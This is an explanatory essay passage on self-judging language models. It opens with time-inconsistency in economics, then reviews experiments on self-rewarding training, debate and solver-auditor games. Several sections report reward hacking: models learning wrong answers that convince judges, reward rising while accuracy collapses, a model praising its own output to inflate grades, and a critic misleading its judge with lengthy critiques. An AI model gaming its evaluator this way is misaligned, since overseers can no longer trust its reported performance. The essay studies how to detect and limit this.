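A referee can also have a reason to depart from the announced rules even if she wants exactly what the players want. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If it could commit to never building flood defences there, nobody would build a house. But people know that once there are houses, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build.

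Their best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% if inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. Both the government and the public want to minimize the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. The losses are:

| | People expect 0% inflation | People expect 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual inflation is 0%** | 20 | 28 |
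| **Actual inflation is 2%** | 16 | 24 |

Once people have formed their expectations, the government's best choice is 2% inflation, whatever they expected. Allowing other rates doesn't change this. People foresee this choice and expect 2%, so the loss is 24. If the government could commit itself to no inflation, the loss would be only 20. A promise of 0% isn't enough, because if people believed it, the government would have a reason to break it.

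This resembles the bond owner who expects to cash her bond early, except that her later self weighs the years differently from her earlier self, while the government's payoff function never changes. The government reconsiders its plan only because people have already formed the expectations the plan was meant to influence. A fixed payoff function is therefore enough for an equilibrium here, but it doesn't make the government keep its word.

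Kydland and Prescott recommend policy rules that are hard to change. They suggest, for example, that the legislature set the rules and that any change take effect only after two years. With such a delay, people would already expect 2% inflation by the time a switch from 0% took effect. The loss would rise from 20 to 24, so the government would have no reason to switch. For this to work, the delay must also apply to any law that would shorten it. Otherwise the government could abolish the delay one day and raise inflation the next.

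## Experiments with language models trained on their own verdicts

A language model can both play the game and set the payoff by answering questions and rating its own answers. Training then makes the answers it rated highly more likely. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine how the model answers and how it judges, so a round of training can change its verdict on an answer it has already seen.

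Some experiments use a *frozen* judge, whose weights stay the same throughout. This judge may make mistakes, but it is a fixed payoff function, so maximizing its score is an ordinary optimization problem. Other experiments use an *updated* judge, so the payoff function changes along with the player. Only these experiments directly test the claim that an agent that scores itself has no equilibrium.

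### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method. They started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of graded ones. Each later round had four steps:

1. The model writes four responses to each new prompt.
2. It grades each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average becomes the response's score.
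3. The best and worst responses to a prompt form a pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
4. Training makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The resulting model both writes and grades responses in the next round, so the judge is updated along with the writer. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's grades with human rankings. The first model ordered 78.7% of pairs as people did, the second 80.4% and the third 81.7%, so the payoff function moved towards human judgement over two rounds. The responses seemed to improve as well. GPT-4 rated the third model's responses above the second's in 47.7% of comparisons and below them in 12.5%, with the rest tied. But the third model's responses were also more than twice as long as the first's, and graders tend to favour longer responses.

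Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but they stopped at three models. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a run of the same method with four models. On that paper's test, the judge's agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, fell to 60.2% and ended at 61.5%. Four models are too few to tell whether the judge was stabilizing or drifting.

### How a moving judge can settle

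In each round, training finds a better reply to the model's old verdicts, which are already fixed, and the verdicts change afterwards. This is repeated adjustment, whereas a hedonistic agent scores a plan by the function that the plan installs. No step in Yuan and colleagues' method rewards the model for becoming a more generous judge, although it may become one as a side effect.

If the judge started giving every response full marks, training would stop, because no pairs would have unequal scores. The model would then keep writing however it happened to write at that point. A constant payoff function is therefore a fixed point of the method.

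*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified version of the loop settles. The judge, which is also updated, scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. Each round maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The exact solution raises every answer's probability to some power above 1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

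Suppose the power is 2 and the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Repeatedly squaring and rescaling these raises the first answer's probability to 0.66, then 0.87, then 0.98. The model becomes certain of the answer it already favoured, and its verdicts then stop changing. So a payoff function that changes with the player can still lead to a fixed point. Certainty about any of the three answers is a fixed point, and the model reaches the one it favoured at the start.

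Fu and colleagues show that the influence of a starting model's low confidence fades exponentially over the rounds. They measure low confidence by averaging 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the exact version of the loop, the most likely answer never changes, so if it was wrong at the start, the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. Their guarantees also assume that this answer always stays clearly more likely than the second most likely one, and their judge is much simpler than one that reads a response and grades it.

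### A pass rate that rises without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's verdicts can drift from the truth. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, accepted or rejected them without an answer key, and trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou then used a hidden key to check its answers to 1,319 other questions. The instructions stopped the model from reasoning at length before answering, which made mistakes more likely.

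Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% after two rounds, while the share of correct answers fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. In runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

Zhou describes one model that answers, judges and trains, but doesn't specify whether the newly trained weights also do the judging. A separate test shows that the result doesn't depend on this. When Zhou froze the original judge, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. Judges from other model families, which had taken no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that look right. An agent that maximizes a fixed but faulty payoff function would do the same, so the experiment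 provides little evidence about whether a changing one has an equilibrium.

The problem seems to come from the judge's reward rather than the training technique. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

Zhou also derives a limit on this gap. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

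pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which can't exceed 1 − *a*. The judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so it can't overstate it by more than the share of answers that are wrong. If accuracy stays about the same during training, as it did here, the model's starting accuracy gives the limit in advance:

| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
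|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths without long reasoning, 4B model** | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| **Maths without long reasoning, 8B model** | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| **Maths with long reasoning, 4B model** | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| **Factual questions, 4B model** | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The danger is therefore greatest where the model is often wrong, but even there the outcome varies. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose sharply in only three of five runs.

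### Making the judge answer first

Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from one trained model. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

A judge told to recompute the answer before scoring still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a matching one. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Zhou used that verdict as the training reward for two rounds, and it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy didn't improve, because a better judge doesn't by itself teach the model anything it can't already do.

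The judge writes its own solution before seeing the model's answer, so the model can't influence that part of the scoring. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Here the judge got 93% of the problems right on its own, far more than the model did in the restricted format. On programming problems, where Zhou picked the judge's favourite among 16 attempts, answering first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

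### Longer training with a live judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) compares frozen and updated judges. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4B Qwen3 model on GSM8K problems and let it reason before answering. A judge was shown each solution and asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". In one version the judge was the model itself with its current weights, and in another it was a copy frozen at the start.

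With the updated judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when Rentschler and Roberts rewarded answers that matched an answer key. Training with the frozen copy as judge worked about as well. Allowing the payoff function to change made little difference over this stretch of training.

With further training under its updated judge, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. Averaging the verdicts of four judges, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Accuracy also fell from its peak under two frozen judges from other model families. So a fixed judge is enough to produce the failure, as in Zhou's experiment, and the collapse isn't evidence that the updated judge left the model without an equilibrium. The model also hadn't yet found a best reply, since its reward was still rising.

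Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answers to some of the training questions. Accuracy stayed steady when the judge had true answers for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. For questions with a true answer provided, the judge can compare the model's answer with one the model cannot change.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why true answers for only 1% of questions are enough to discourage misleading solutions. Suppose a misleading solution raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on an ordinary question, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.00001 when the judge can see the true answer. The logarithm rises by 0.095 in the first case and falls by 11.4 in the second. With true answers for 1% of questions, the average gain is 0.094 and the average loss is 0.114, so misleading the judge lowers the average reward. If the reward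 were the probability itself, the average gain would be 0.089 and the average loss only 0.009.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used a similar mixture to train models to predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. A language-model judge, apparently separate from the model being trained, supplied nine-tenths of the reward, and a fixed program that marks some predictions right or wrong supplied one-tenth. The team observed the model inflating its grades by praising its own output, and credits the fixed program with helping to limit this.

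### Adding a second player

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played two opposing roles with the same weights. As solver it answered a competition-style maths problem, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, whose weights stayed fixed, then voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share *r* of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

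These two rewards always add up to 1, so a judge that accepts everything brings the model no overall gain. The critic also gains by exposing a solution that misleads the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward continued to rise. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for many more steps. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

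The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debate training will usually end with the critic misleading the judge unless a rule like this restrains it. A critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway, because it received no reward for agreeing.

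Because the judge is frozen, this is an ordinary game with a fixed payoff function for each role. The value of a given solution changes as the critic improves, but only as the value of showing heads in matching pennies changes with the opponent's play. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of an equilibrium by matching solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently, and the results showed no clear cycle.

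No other training experiment comes this close to observing an equilibrium. But the test compares each player only with versions separated from it by 5% of the training run, so it can't rule out a better strategy that the model never tried.

### Why the evidence on moving judges is thin

Researchers could test the equilibrium claim by training a model with an updated judge until neither its answers nor its verdicts changed, then repeating this from other starting points to see whether the result was the same. Nobody did this in the experiments above. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three models and Zhou after at most five rounds. Rentschler and Roberts saw a reward that was still climbing, and it could have been approaching a maximum or could have kept climbing.

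The evidence is also narrow. Most of the 2026 experiments use models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems, and they concentrate on maths and programming because researchers can check the answers. A model that judges essays or advice might behave differently. The 2026 papers are preprints and may not yet have passed peer review.

### Staying close to the starting point

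Some designs make a good equilibrium easier to find by tying the players to something that doesn't change. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model with fixed weights to play both parts in a game. A coin toss determines whether the generator is instructed to answer a question correctly or incorrectly. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Each player gets 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

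If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the two players can get the maximum payoff by treating Honolulu as correct and Nairobi as incorrect, or the reverse. Both conventions are equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer the true one.

Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract from each player's payoff a penalty that grows as the player departs from the model's original answers or judgments. Suppose the model originally favours Honolulu over Nairobi by 70% to 30%, both when answering and when judging. They give the penalty a weight of 0.1, and their equations then still have an equilibrium in which the generator names Nairobi as the correct answer about 98% of the time. But their search for an equilibrium starts from the model's original behaviour and reaches the one in which the generator usually names Honolulu. With a weight of 0.5, only one equilibrium remains, and in it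 the generator names Honolulu about 81% of the time.

With this method, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters outscored one with 65 billion on several sets of questions. The method can't correct a model that starts out favouring Nairobi, because the penalty would then pull it towards the wrong answer.

### Changing the rewards by a fixed standard

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the players' payoffs change but kept the standard for choosing them fixed. The solver, a language model, either writes a program or declines to. The auditor, a second language model, either writes a test that the program should fail or approves the program.

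In their simplified model of this game, the solver gains something from misbehaving, but loses more than that if the auditor catches it. Catching it is worth more to the auditor than an audit costs. No pair of definite choices is then an equilibrium:

- If the solver behaves well, audits are a waste, so the auditor stops.
- If the auditor stops, the solver misbehaves.
- If the solver misbehaves, the auditor starts again.
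- If the auditor is watching, the solver behaves well.

The game has one equilibrium in which both players randomize. If misbehaving gains the solver 1 and being caught loses it 4, the auditor checks a quarter of the time, which leaves the solver indifferent between behaving and misbehaving. Doubling the penalty to 8 halves the checking rate to one eighth but doesn't make the solver behave better, because the solver's equilibrium behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that training may not settle at this equilibrium.

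They therefore change the rewards during training. In each round, a controller picks one of eight reward rules, both models train under it, and the controller tests them on problems held back from training. A fixed table, which neither the models nor the controller can alter, gives each result a value: 1 for a correct program that the auditor passes, 0.5 for a wrong one that it catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that it passes. The controller learns to pick rules that lead to high values.

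Agarwal and colleagues trained language models of 7 billion parameters on the models' own verdicts. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 0.619 to 0.286. The share ended at about 0.60 under each of two fixed reward rules. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

The solver also submitted fewer wrong programs on a different set of programming problems, 57% compared with 84% under one of the fixed rules. But it declined so often that it did worse than the starting model by the table's values. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the table to suit the new problems, which someone outside the system would have to do.
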